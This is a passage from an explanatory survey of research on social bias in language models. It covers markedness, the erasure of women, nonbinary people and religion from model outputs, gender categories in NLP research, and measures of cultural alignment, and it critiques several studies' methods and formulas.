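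In one study, newer models agreed more about marked groups than about the norm. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) tested AI companions with different racial identities on GPT-5 nano, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 9B. All three models portrayed Asian companions as significantly more submissive than white ones, which recalls the "petite" and "delicate" women of 2023. For aggression, the models largely agreed about the minority companions and disagreed most about the white ones, possibly because there is a familiar script for an Asian companion but none for a white one, so each model portrays the white companion differently. With only three models, this is only a suggestion. All three are also small, and none of these newer studies covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might behave differently.

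### Whether the tests needed the theory

In *Marked Personas*, the theory of markedness gave Cheng and colleagues a reason to treat compliments as evidence of bias. Many tests at the time looked for negative language and would not have flagged a list that includes "beautiful", "strength" and "grace". A researcher who had never heard of markedness could have found most of the words the paper reports, but might well have ignored them. The arithmetic came from political science and one of the prompts from a study of human writers. As a check, Cheng and colleagues also trained a program to tell each group's personas from all the others. This method does not assume any norm, and it picked out many of the same words.

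The study could have further tested its assumption that White men are the norm. If they are, the words that distinguish other groups should refer to group membership more often than the words that distinguish White men do, and the study could have counted these references instead of relying on judgment by eye. It could also have added the prompt "Describe a person" and checked which group's personas the replies resembled. If the replies had been as close to the personas of Black women as to those of White men, the choice of unmarked groups would have been wrong for that model.

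Hofmann and colleagues took their method from social psychology, and researchers had already shown that abuse detectors rate African American English as more offensive. Their decision to compare covert with overt attitudes came from theory. They cite the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who argues that many Americans avoid mentioning race while still holding negative beliefs about racial minorities. Without this argument, a researcher who saw GPT-4 call African Americans "brilliant" might not have gone on to test for covert attitudes.

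The study by Wang and colleagues depends most on theory. Feminist philosophers have long argued that people who speak for a group from outside misrepresent it. The researchers tested this claim, and their results contradicted it for some groups. When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, identity made hardly any difference. Markedness helps explain their result for white people, but only after the fact, and it should apply to other unmarked groups too. Men and people without disabilities also rarely mention those identities, yet the models did not consistently portray either group the way outsiders do.

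## Erasure: missing characters and missing categories

Erasure here means the absence of a group from texts or outputs where it could have appeared. The missing element may be characters, as when every doctor in a set of stories is a man, or the category itself, as on a form with boxes only for "male" and "female". If a model never writes about a group, a method that compares its descriptions of different groups has nothing to measure for that group, and the model may appear unbiased.

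### Symbolic annihilation and archival silence

In 1976 George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that appearing in television's fictional world gives people a kind of social existence, and that absence amounts to "symbolic annihilation". Two years later Gaye Tuchman used the phrase to cover omission, trivialisation and condemnation. Women were about half of the American population and over 40 per cent of its workforce, but relatively few appeared on television. Scriptwriters tended to condemn those who had jobs and treat the others as childlike ornaments. Tuchman's comparison with the population and the workforce is as important as the vocabulary, because it is needed to show that women were underrepresented.

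The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot asked how absences get into the historical record. *Silencing the Past* (1995) describes four moments when this can happen: when people make sources, when somebody gathers them into an archive, when a writer retrieves them for a narrative, and when later generations decide what mattered. Trouillot's main case was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. In 1790, the year before it began, a French colonist wrote home that a revolt among the slaves was impossible. Trouillot argued that Europeans lacked the concepts to recognise a revolution by slaves even while it was happening. Later historians either left the revolution out or broke it into separate incidents without political meaning, which is close to what Tuchman called trivialisation.

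A training corpus goes through similar moments. Somebody writes a page, a program copies it from the web, a filter keeps or discards it, and training makes some continuations more probable than others. A group can drop out at any of these points, and a model's output alone does not reveal which.

Some missing testimony cannot be recovered. In the essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman wrote about two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. A London court tried the captain for murder in 1792 and acquitted him. The trial preserved one girl's name, Venus, and almost nothing else about her. Hartman considered imagining a friendship between the two girls, but decided that she would mostly be consoling herself. Developers who fill the gaps in a corpus with generated text face a similar problem, because they can add words about enslaved girls without adding any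 testimony from them.

### Counting an absence

Every text leaves out almost everything, so an omission can count as erasure only if someone had a reason to expect what is missing. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) list six things that a researcher has to specify before claiming erasure. (NLP, or natural language processing, is research on programs that handle human language.) They define erasure as de-emphasizing a target compared with an alternative that would do less to repeat an undesirable pattern. Suppose that a junior engineer called Amina proposes a plan at a meeting and her colleagues adopt it, but a program's summary says only that "the team" chose a plan.

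| Component | What the researcher has to decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what is missing or played down | Amina's contribution |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for it | The summary |
| Background conditions | Which undesirable pattern the text might repeat | Junior staff losing credit for their ideas |
| Base knowledge | What information the text should reflect | The recording of the meeting |
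| Alternative | What a better text would have been like | A summary that names whoever proposed the plan |
| De-emphasis | How the difference shows | "The team" in place of a name |

The base knowledge guards against unreasonable complaints. If nobody at the meeting mentioned Amina's nationality, the summary has not erased it. But there is no recording to check a requested story against, so the expectation must have another source. The background conditions involve a value judgement. Someone who believes that credit belongs to teams could accept every fact in the table and still deny that anything was erased.

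In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues applied Tuchman's idea to language models. They distinguish *omission*, where a culture does not appear at all, from *simplification*, where only a narrow picture of it appears. To test for omission, they told a model that they liked something, such as art or museums, and asked which city they should visit. Eight of the world's 22 regions, including Polynesia and Eastern Africa, never appeared in 280 responses.

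Whether these zeros are surprising depends on the standard of comparison. Eastern Africa has about 6 per cent of the world's people, so if each of the 280 responses had named one city in proportion to population, the region would have come up about 17 times. Polynesia has about one person in 10,000, so by the same standard it would not be expected to appear at all. Tourist numbers would give different expectations, since Polynesia attracts many visitors for its size.

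Qadri and colleagues also found that the regions that did appear were simplified. Every mention of Northern Europe was of London, and Southern Asia came up often only when the user asked about spirituality. In a separate test, crowdworkers labelled the themes in 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest for culture were Western, while nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia.

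### Talking animals and their pronouns

Before testing any models, Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington worked with journalists at *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, to analyse 300 popular children's books. Of the 13 most common animals, only cats, ducks and birds were more often female than male (UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026). In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) then asked how language models would assign gender to animal characters. They expected developers to have paid less attention to stories about animals than to stories about doctors or flight attendants, which researchers have often tested.

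They gave six models the beginning of a story to finish in up to three sentences: "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ..." They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. They collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in all. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

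The animal was masculine in 40.6 per cent of the stories (9,673) and feminine in 2.2 per cent (513). In 38.2 per cent it had a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", and in the other 19 per cent the model used no pronoun and repeated the animal's name. The feminine count may be slightly too high. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, the program had found all the feminine characters, but a fifth of its feminine labels were wrong.

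The human comparison comes from a survey in which 1,327 people finished almost the same story. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Source | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Feminine share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
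| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models, river stories only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| People (river stories only) | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The animal strongly affected whether a character was feminine, while temperature and place made little difference. Just over half of the feminine characters were cats. The models made only 8 of 3,400 bears and 19 of 3,400 dogs feminine, whereas people made 11 per cent of bears and 13 per cent of dogs feminine. Claude was the only model that wrote at least one feminine character for every animal, and all nine of Mistral's feminine characters were cats.

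Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine character. They reached that figure by comparing people's river stories with the models' stories from all four places. In the river stories alone, the ratio is 13.4 to 2.8, or about 4.8. The models also used fewer masculine pronouns than people did in that setting, so they differ from people in creating fewer feminine characters rather than more masculine ones.

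The survey respondents were not a representative sample, since they were readers of *The Pudding* who answered a post or an email offering a chance to win merchandise. Of those who gave their gender, 56 per cent were women. A different group might well have written more or fewer feminine animals. A comparison with parity would not depend on the survey, and by that standard the people's stories are also biased, though much less so.

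*Neutrality Bites* argues that neutral language may make the erasure of feminine characters worse. Walsh told UW News that companies might be using neutrality to avoid gender bias, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this hypothesis about post-training. The figures support only part of the argument. In the river stories, 34.4 per cent of the models' characters had a gender. If the models had been more neutral than people but had kept the same gender balance among the remaining characters, about a quarter of these would have been feminine, or 8.7 per cent of all characters. The actual figure was 2.8 per cent, so greater neutrality alone would account for less than half of the gap between models and people.

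Neutral pronouns could still do more damage if they mostly replaced feminine ones. Cats and birds fit this explanation, because people often made them feminine, while the models left 89 per cent of the cats and 99 per cent of the birds in the river stories without a gender. Dogs are an exception, since the models gave them a gender more often than people did and still hardly ever made one female. OLMo 3 also counts against a simple version of the argument, because it was the most neutral model and had by far the most balanced characters when it did assign a gender. On this evidence, neutral pronouns mainly hide an imbalance that has some other cause.

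Nobody has tested how readers picture the neutral animals. If children imagine most of them as male, the neutral stories add to the imbalance. The theory of markedness predicts that they will, because a character with no stated gender would count as the unmarked one. But if children imagine an animal like themselves, a story about "the pig" might suit more of them than a story about "him" or "her". An experiment in which children draw the characters could help settle the question.

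A close reader of only one of these stories would find nothing wrong with it, since no particular bear has to be female. The erasure becomes visible only by counting across the whole set. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have released several generations since, so the percentages may no longer describe what a parent would get today. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differ greatly despite coming from the same company, which is a reason not to guess the direction of any change.

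### More women, described differently

An obvious remedy is to have models write about women more often, and some already do in biographies of people at work. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. On average the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations where most American workers are men. In many occupations that are already mostly female, 90 to 100 per cent of the generated people were women. This tendency was stronger in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 than in the older GPT-3.5.

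To find out whether the women and men were described in the same way, Mickel and colleagues adapted the Marked Personas method. They found the words that distinguished the female engineers from the male ones, for example, when the prompt had left gender open. They did the same for prompts that asked for "a woman" or "a man", and measured how close the two sets of words were. For each word *c* in a set *C*, they took the distance *d* to the nearest word *t* in a target set *T*, and averaged these distances:

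CH(*C*, *T*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ min *d*(*c*, *t*)

The bias score of a set of words is its distance from the words for specified women minus its distance from the words for specified men. If the words about female engineers are 0.4 from the words for specified women and 0.7 from the words for specified men, their score is −0.3. A negative score means the set is closer to the words for specified women.

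When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the biographies of women used words closer to those in biographies where the prompt specified a woman, and the same was true for men. This held for every occupation and model with enough data. An engineer's biography therefore varied with gender in more than the pronoun. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were more common for women, and words related to sport were more common for men. The pattern was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5.

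The distances come from a word embedding, which has gender associations of its own, so the embedding may account for part of the closeness. The word lists avoid this problem, but interpreting them again requires a standard for what counts as unbiased. Mickel and colleagues expected an unbiased model to show no significant difference between women and men. Someone else might want the biographies to reflect real differences in working life, and women may in fact do more of the unpaid work on diversity committees. Mickel and colleagues object to reflecting that difference too, because doing so treats the extra work as a natural part of being a woman in the job.

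These results fit Tuchman's view that a group can be present and still suffer symbolic annihilation. They also show that a single count reveals little about a model. A researcher who tested GPT-4o mini only on occupations might conclude that OpenAI's models favour women, while one who tested GPT-4o only on animals would conclude that they almost never write about females. On sexuality, *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports that models write identifiably different text for queer and non-queer people, so including queer characters is not enough to give them the same range of lives.

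Nonbinary people were almost completely missing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote about no nonbinary people in any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o mini wrote about none in 35 of them. About 1.6 per cent of Americans are nonbinary, and GPT-4o mini exceeded that share in only 12 occupations. Mickel and colleagues had to leave nonbinary people out of their analysis of descriptions because there were too few texts to compare. This fits Trouillot's account of how people missing from the sources are then left out of the research.

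### Religion in everyday advice

Language models can omit perspectives as well as people. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion when someone asks for advice about topics like grief, forgiveness or an affair. The researchers, who come from four religiously affiliated American universities, argue that a secular answer is not necessarily neutral.

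The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions. Each participant rated ten questions from 1 to 5 according to whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe". The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 models, and another model judged whether each answer mentioned religion at all. About one answer in twelve did (an average score of 0.084).

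The researchers picked the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people and models, which guaranteed a large gap, so 0.084 is not an estimate of how often models mention religion in general. The correlation across all 343 questions, which is more informative, was only 0.257, so models did not reliably mention religion where people most expected it. The survey questions were also about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a computer program to do so.

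Another difficulty in measuring absences is that someone has to decide what counts as religious content. The judging rules gave full marks for any religious practice, including meditation, which many people practise without any religion. But one answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" counted as having no religious content. The researchers' account of where religion is missing is also inconsistent, since one passage lists grief among the subjects where models mentioned religion most and another among those where they mentioned it least.

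The score also does not depend on which religion an answer mentions. A model that suggested a Christian pastor to everyone would get full marks, although a Muslim or Hindu user might reasonably feel left out. Testing for this erasure would require a separate expectation for each religion, and those expectations would differ from place to place, for example between Utah and Uttar Pradesh.

### The gender categories researchers use

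Researchers can find that a group is missing only if they have a category for it. In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (2022), Hannah Devinney and colleagues surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in language processing and found that over 93 per cent treated gender as binary. Only 7 per cent gave a proper definition of gender that included transgender or nonbinary people, and more than half of those did not apply it in their analysis. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion from 304 papers.

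More recent surveys suggest only modest change. Ghosh and Wilson found that 151 of the 189 papers on bias they surveyed dealt with gender, and that 138 of these used only two genders. In 114 of the 138, the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation. They often explained that the available labelled datasets contained only men and women, and new studies built on those datasets have the same gap. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a somewhat wider range in its field, with nonbinary identities in 17 per cent of studies and transgender identities in 8 per cent. It also describes a case where translation removed the gender distinction being tested. Finnish uses one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so two English test sentences that differ only in the pronoun become identical in Finnish.

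Using two gender categories is not always a mistake. A study of whether a bank's software treats men and women equally can answer that question without covering every gender. But if researchers describe a result about two groups as a result about gender as a whole, readers may assume that nobody else was affected.

### Butler and the imaginable

The philosopher Judith Butler offers one reason some categories are so easily left out. *Gender Trouble* (1990) argues that people become recognisable as men or women by repeating acts that others already understand as masculine or feminine, such as ways of dressing, moving and speaking. On this view, these acts create a person's gender rather than express one that was already there. Butler calls this performativity. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do what they describe, as when an official pronounces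 two people married. Butler's example in a later book is the announcement "It's a girl", which begins years of treatment that teach the child to be one.

Language limits this process because people need words for a life to live it intelligibly. Butler writes of an "imaginable domain" of gender. English has long had ordinary words for a male man and a female woman, and few for anybody else, so other lives can seem abnormal or even impossible. The colonist who thought a slave revolt impossible was limited in a similar way. Butler goes further than many theorists by arguing that people construct the category of sex, not only gender. But people have to keep repeating a norm, and they can repeat it differently, which Butler saw as the main opportunity for change.

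*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) applies these ideas by measuring how strongly 16 language models reflect what it calls the "folk understanding" of gender, the belief that gender is binary, permanent and physical. The paper points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues, while removing stereotypes about jobs, deliberately kept the analogy that pairs "he" with prostate cancer and "she" with ovarian cancer. A transgender man may have ovaries, so the corrected embedding still ties gender to the body.

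Each test sentence begins with a sex characteristic, as in "The person who has testosterone is". People conventionally treat five of the ten characteristics as male and five as female. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gives to each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use. They compared these probabilities using log-probability ratios, as in the test for dialect prejudice. Here a positive ratio means that an ending is more likely after a female characteristic, such as estrogen, than after the matching male one.

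The models always gave the highest probability to "a man" or "a woman". This is weak evidence of erasure, because most people are men or women and a perfectly informed guesser would choose the same endings. A comparison with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse", gives stronger evidence. T5-3B, a model from Google, consistently gave all five of the other gender terms a lower probability than the typical noun. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Apparently the models had not learned that these words describe people, or the words were too rare in the training data for this to affect their probabilities.

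A second test used sentences that began with a person's gender and ended with one of 110 illnesses, as in "The person who is nonbinary has anxiety". Compared with "a man", the transgender and gender-diverse terms made mental illnesses more likely relative to physical ones in all the families of models. The term "a woman" did so only in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older families. Hafner and colleagues connect the result to the long period when psychiatrists classified gender variance as a disorder, and they warn that a medical program might mistake a physical illness for a mental one. Some of the associations may also come from accurate reports that transgender people have high rates of depression, and the researchers did not compare the models with medical data. However, such reports would not explain why GPT-2 made coronavirus less likely for all of these groups.

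### A formula that does not match its results

Hafner and colleagues also report that larger models tie gender more closely to sex. They combined the results for each model into a single score, which is supposed to be positive if the model favours the folk understanding and negative if it favours the alternatives. As printed, the formula is

score = (1/7) Σ [ln P(conventional ending) − Σ ln P(other ending)]

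The outer sum covers the ten characteristics, and the inner sum covers the six other endings. For instance, after "testosterone", "a man" counts positively and the other six endings count negatively.

A model with no preference gets a positive score, when it should get zero, because the formula adds one log probability for each characteristic and subtracts six. If all seven endings have the same probability *p*, each characteristic contributes ln *p* − 6 ln *p* = −5 ln *p*. Summing over ten characteristics and dividing by seven gives −(50/7) ln *p*. Seven different endings cannot each have a probability above 1/7, so the lowest possible score for an indifferent model is (50/7) × ln 7, or about 13.9. If each ending had a probability of 0.01, the score would be 32.9.

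The published scores run from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Mixtral chose the conventional ending for all ten characteristics, and under the printed formula any model that does so must score at least 13.9 (or 6.0 with logarithms to base 10). The researchers must therefore have calculated something else. They may have subtracted the average for the other endings from the average for the conventional ones, which does give zero for a model with no preference. In that case, the conventional endings would typically be about 25 times as likely as the others for Mixtral, and about 1.5 times as likely for the smallest T5 model. Neither the paper by Hafner and colleagues nor its project page links to the code, so readers cannot check this.

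The claim about size depends on these scores, which have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the largest models also tend to be newer and to have different training data. The largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest, which is better evidence that size itself matters. The results for individual endings and for illnesses do not use the faulty formula, so they are unaffected. All 16 models are openly available and now old. Their training data ends in 2023 or earlier, and many younger people have been writing about gender online since then.

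### What remains of performativity in the test

The test preserves Butler's claim that language makes some combinations of sex and gender easier to express than others. Probability is a reasonable measure of this, since a model will seldom predict a combination that writers seldom use. It is a less reasonable measure of what is imaginable, because a model may give "genderfluid" a tiny probability after a sentence about estrogen and still define the word correctly when a user asks. Researchers could test whether a category is really missing by asking models to explain the terms and write about people who use them, then having people who use the terms judge the results.

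Performativity concerns acts that people repeat over time, in front of others who may punish a mistake. A single sentence with no speaker or listener contains none of this. Hafner and colleagues could reply that a model's probabilities summarise a very large number of past repetitions, so one sentence reveals what many writers have done. That seems right, but the probabilities show only the result of the repetition. To study the process, researchers would have to follow a model through a long conversation and check, for example, whether it keeps using "they" for someone after the user asks it to, or returns to "he" a few replies later.

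Butler's argument about sex is also largely missing. To calculate a score, the researchers first had to sort their ten characteristics into male and female, which is part of what Butler questions. Nearly everybody has both testosterone and estrogen, so "The person who has testosterone is a woman" is true of about half the population, yet the researchers score it as subversive. The sorting is defensible in a test of whether models reproduce a common belief, but it means that the test cannot show where that belief came from.

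Butler's hope that people might repeat norms differently is easier to study in fiction. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) compares science fiction with general fiction by hiding words that refer to gender and having a language model predict them. It examines whether a genre with other arrangements of gender also uses different language for them. A low probability, which in the audit by Hafner and colleagues suggests that a model has failed to learn a category, may in a novel mark a sentence where the writer did something new.

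## What counts as culture, and who judges a portrayal

Researchers have more trouble deciding what to count when they study how a model portrays a culture than when they compare how it writes about women and men, where they can at least agree on some of the words. Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic and one of the founders of British cultural studies, wrote in *Keywords* (1976) that "culture" is among the most complicated words in English. The senses he distinguished include a population's whole way of life, as in "Japanese culture", and works and practices, especially artistic ones, such as novels, films and dances.

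Klein and colleagues advise AI researchers to state which sense of "culture" they mean, because a language model involves both. The people who wrote its training text belonged to cultures in the first sense, and the text itself is culture in the second. A model might answer questions about Japanese films well and still give office advice that would suit only an American.

In *Thick Description* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz distinguished two ways of describing what people do, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, another boy winks at a friend, and a third makes fun of the wink by imitating it badly. A thin description records the same movement three times, while a thick description explains what each boy was doing, which requires knowing what a wink means to them. By this standard, a survey answer is thin because it doesn't record why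 the person gave it. Two people may both answer that God is "very important" to them, one out of devotion and the other out of worry about what the neighbours would think.

### Country and language as proxies

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveys 90 papers about culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024. None of them explicitly defined "culture". They defined it indirectly through their choice of data, which served as a proxy for culture. Some proxies identify a population, most often by region (37 papers), language (35) or both (17). Others cover a subject, such as food, etiquette or values. Few papers considered caste, which the survey attributes to the influence of Western debates about diversity.

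Adilazuarda and colleagues treat thin description as the outsider's view and thick description as one that includes people's own explanations. This is a useful simplification, but Geertz, an American who wrote about Bali and Morocco, thought an outsider could interpret a culture well. On that view, belonging to a culture helps someone judge a portrayal of it but is not strictly necessary.

Every proxy for culture fits some places better than others. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) uses a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and treats the language of the prompt as a sign of the country. It favours countries whose main language is not widely spoken elsewhere, which makes Japanese a fair substitute for Japan, but the approach would work badly for Nigeria or Switzerland. Speaking a language also does not guarantee knowing how its speakers live.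 *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that even models built for particular regions lack cultural alignment.

### Distance from national survey answers

The World Values Survey regularly asks large, representative samples of people around the world about subjects such as religion, trust and authority. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

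Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and told each to answer as "an average human being". They converted the answers into a position on the map and measured its distance from each of 107 countries and territories. If the model is at (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ) and the country at (*x*꜀, *y*꜀), the distance is

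*d* = √[(*x*ₘ − *x*꜀)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)²]

All five models leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and farthest from Jordan. No model could score perfectly on this test, because a single point cannot be close to all 107 countries spread across the map. The direction of the lean is more informative than the average distance, because there is no particular reason to expect the average person's values to resemble those of Finns.

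Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Country | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country improved the match for 71 per cent of countries, but made it much worse for some countries that the model already resembled. GPT-4o may have answered like a stereotypical Finn rather than a typical one, but the distance alone does not show which way its answers moved.

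Tao and colleagues averaged their results over ten wordings of the instruction and saw no systematic effect of wording. Later researchers varied the questions more and found large effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

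Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test on 12 models with 30 versions of the instruction, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. With neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side, including three Chinese models from the Qwen family. But a change of tone moved one model, Mistral 7B, by up to 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

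NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42 per cent) of the 117 combinations for which they could calculate it.

The ratio compares models with each other, not with countries, so those 42 per cent of answers may still be useful. Suppose a model's answers about abortion, on a scale from 1 to 10, have a standard deviation of 0.3 between repetitions and 0.5 between wordings, while the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so the question does not reliably distinguish this model from the others. It could still easily distinguish the model from a country whose average answer is five points lower. The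 general Western lean can therefore be real even though a particular model's coordinates are unreliable.

Refusals are another problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every version, and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. Questions like these account for much of the distance between countries on the map. All of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts were also in English, so models made for Chinese or Arabic speakers might have answered differently in those languages.

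*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, using scenarios with two defensible choices instead of survey questions. Changes such as the model's assigned role or the scenario's topic moved the scores of the 20 models tested by over 20 per cent of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. Averaging over many scenarios may cancel some of the noise that affects a single survey question. A stable ranking could be enough for a company choosing between models, but it does not show how close any of them is to Jordan.

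A model's survey answers also probably don't predict what it writes. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study in which models answered a values questionnaire and completed descriptions of situations in their own words. The median correlation between a model's values on the two tasks was only 0.04. Research on how a model portrays a culture in stories should therefore test the stories it writes.

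### Western and Arab names, food and clothes

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) came closer to Williams's second sense of culture by measuring the probability a model assigns to foods, drinks, clothes, authors and other items. They made 628 prompts from Arabic tweets by removing the item each person had mentioned. In 250 of these, the rest of the tweet made an Arab setting clear. They also compiled 20,368 items and classified each as Arab or Western.

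Their score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the Western item a higher probability than the Arab one. Suppose a model gives two Arab drinks probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, and two Western drinks 0.02 and 0.005. The Western drink has the higher probability in only one of the four possible pairs (0.02 against 0.01), so the score is 25 per cent.

When a prompt has an Arab setting, the score should be close to zero. The models' average scores were mostly between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as for prompts without a cultural setting. Even models trained only on Arabic did badly, perhaps because much Arabic text discusses Western topics. Naous and colleagues call this a preference for Western items, but a model that ignored the setting and had no preference would score 50 per cent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models failed to use the context than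 that they favoured the West.

The score also depends on what counts as Arab. Two native Arabic-speaking students classified many of the items and agreed very closely. They counted traditional clothes, such as the jellabiya, as Arab, and the hoodie as Western. By this rule, a story about a student in Cairo who puts on a hoodie has moved towards Western culture. In a separate test, Naous and colleagues found that models' stories associated Arab names with poverty and tradition. A model can therefore score better on their measure of bias by associating Arabs with tradition, although they treat that association as a stereotype when they analyse the stories.

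Researchers can also ask people what matters in their own culture instead of classifying items themselves. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used open-ended survey answers from nine countries. A program sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and architecture, and the researchers looked for the same categories in three models' descriptions of each country. Descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to match the survey answers less well for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend.

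The three models' errors also had a correlation of more than 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues interpret as a systemic problem. Much of this correlation could come from the length of the answers. People often named only a few things, while a model's long description can mention nearly everything. A model that mentioned all 11 categories every time would give each about 9 per cent of its mentions, but architecture made up 45 per cent of the residents' mentions on average. Three models with equally long answers would therefore all appear to underrepresent architecture by a similar amount, even if they had no shared bias about the countries.

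### Hall's regime of representation and the active viewer

These tests mostly compare answers or items one at a time. Stuart Hall thought that pictures of a group have to be read together, because each affects what the others mean. In *The Spectacle of the 'Other'*, he used the term "regime of representation" for all the images and texts through which a society portrays difference at a given time. A photograph of a dusty street in Peshawar, Pakistan, may be accurate. But if nearly every picture of Peshawar that foreigners see shows dust and poverty, they may think the whole city looks like that. Nobody can see a regime in a single picture, so counting what many pictures show can help to identify one. The concept also concerns power, because the people of Peshawar have little control over which pictures circulate abroad.

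In *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973), Hall argued that broadcasters encode a meaning in a programme using their own professional habits and assumptions. Viewers decode the programme using theirs, so the two meanings may differ. Hall's examples included news about limits on pay. Suppose a report says that workers must accept smaller rises in the national interest. A viewer who agrees gives it a *dominant* reading, which matches the encoded meaning. A viewer who accepts the general argument but still intends to strike for better pay at her own factory gives it a *negotiated* reading. A viewer who fully understands the report but takes "the national interest" to mean the employers' interest gives it an *oppositional* reading.

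David Morley tested this model by showing episodes of a BBC current affairs programme to 29 groups and discussing them with each group. In *The 'Nationwide' Audience* (1980), he reported that bank managers and apprentices both tended towards dominant readings, despite belonging to different classes, while trade union shop stewards were much more oppositional. People's interpretations therefore followed a pattern, but class alone did not explain it.

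When a language model produces a message, it is unclear who encodes it, but people still decode it. Bias researchers often ask several people to label a text and treat disagreement between them as noise. Hall's encoding/decoding model gives researchers a reason to check first whether the people who disagree hold different social positions.

### South Asian participants on generated images

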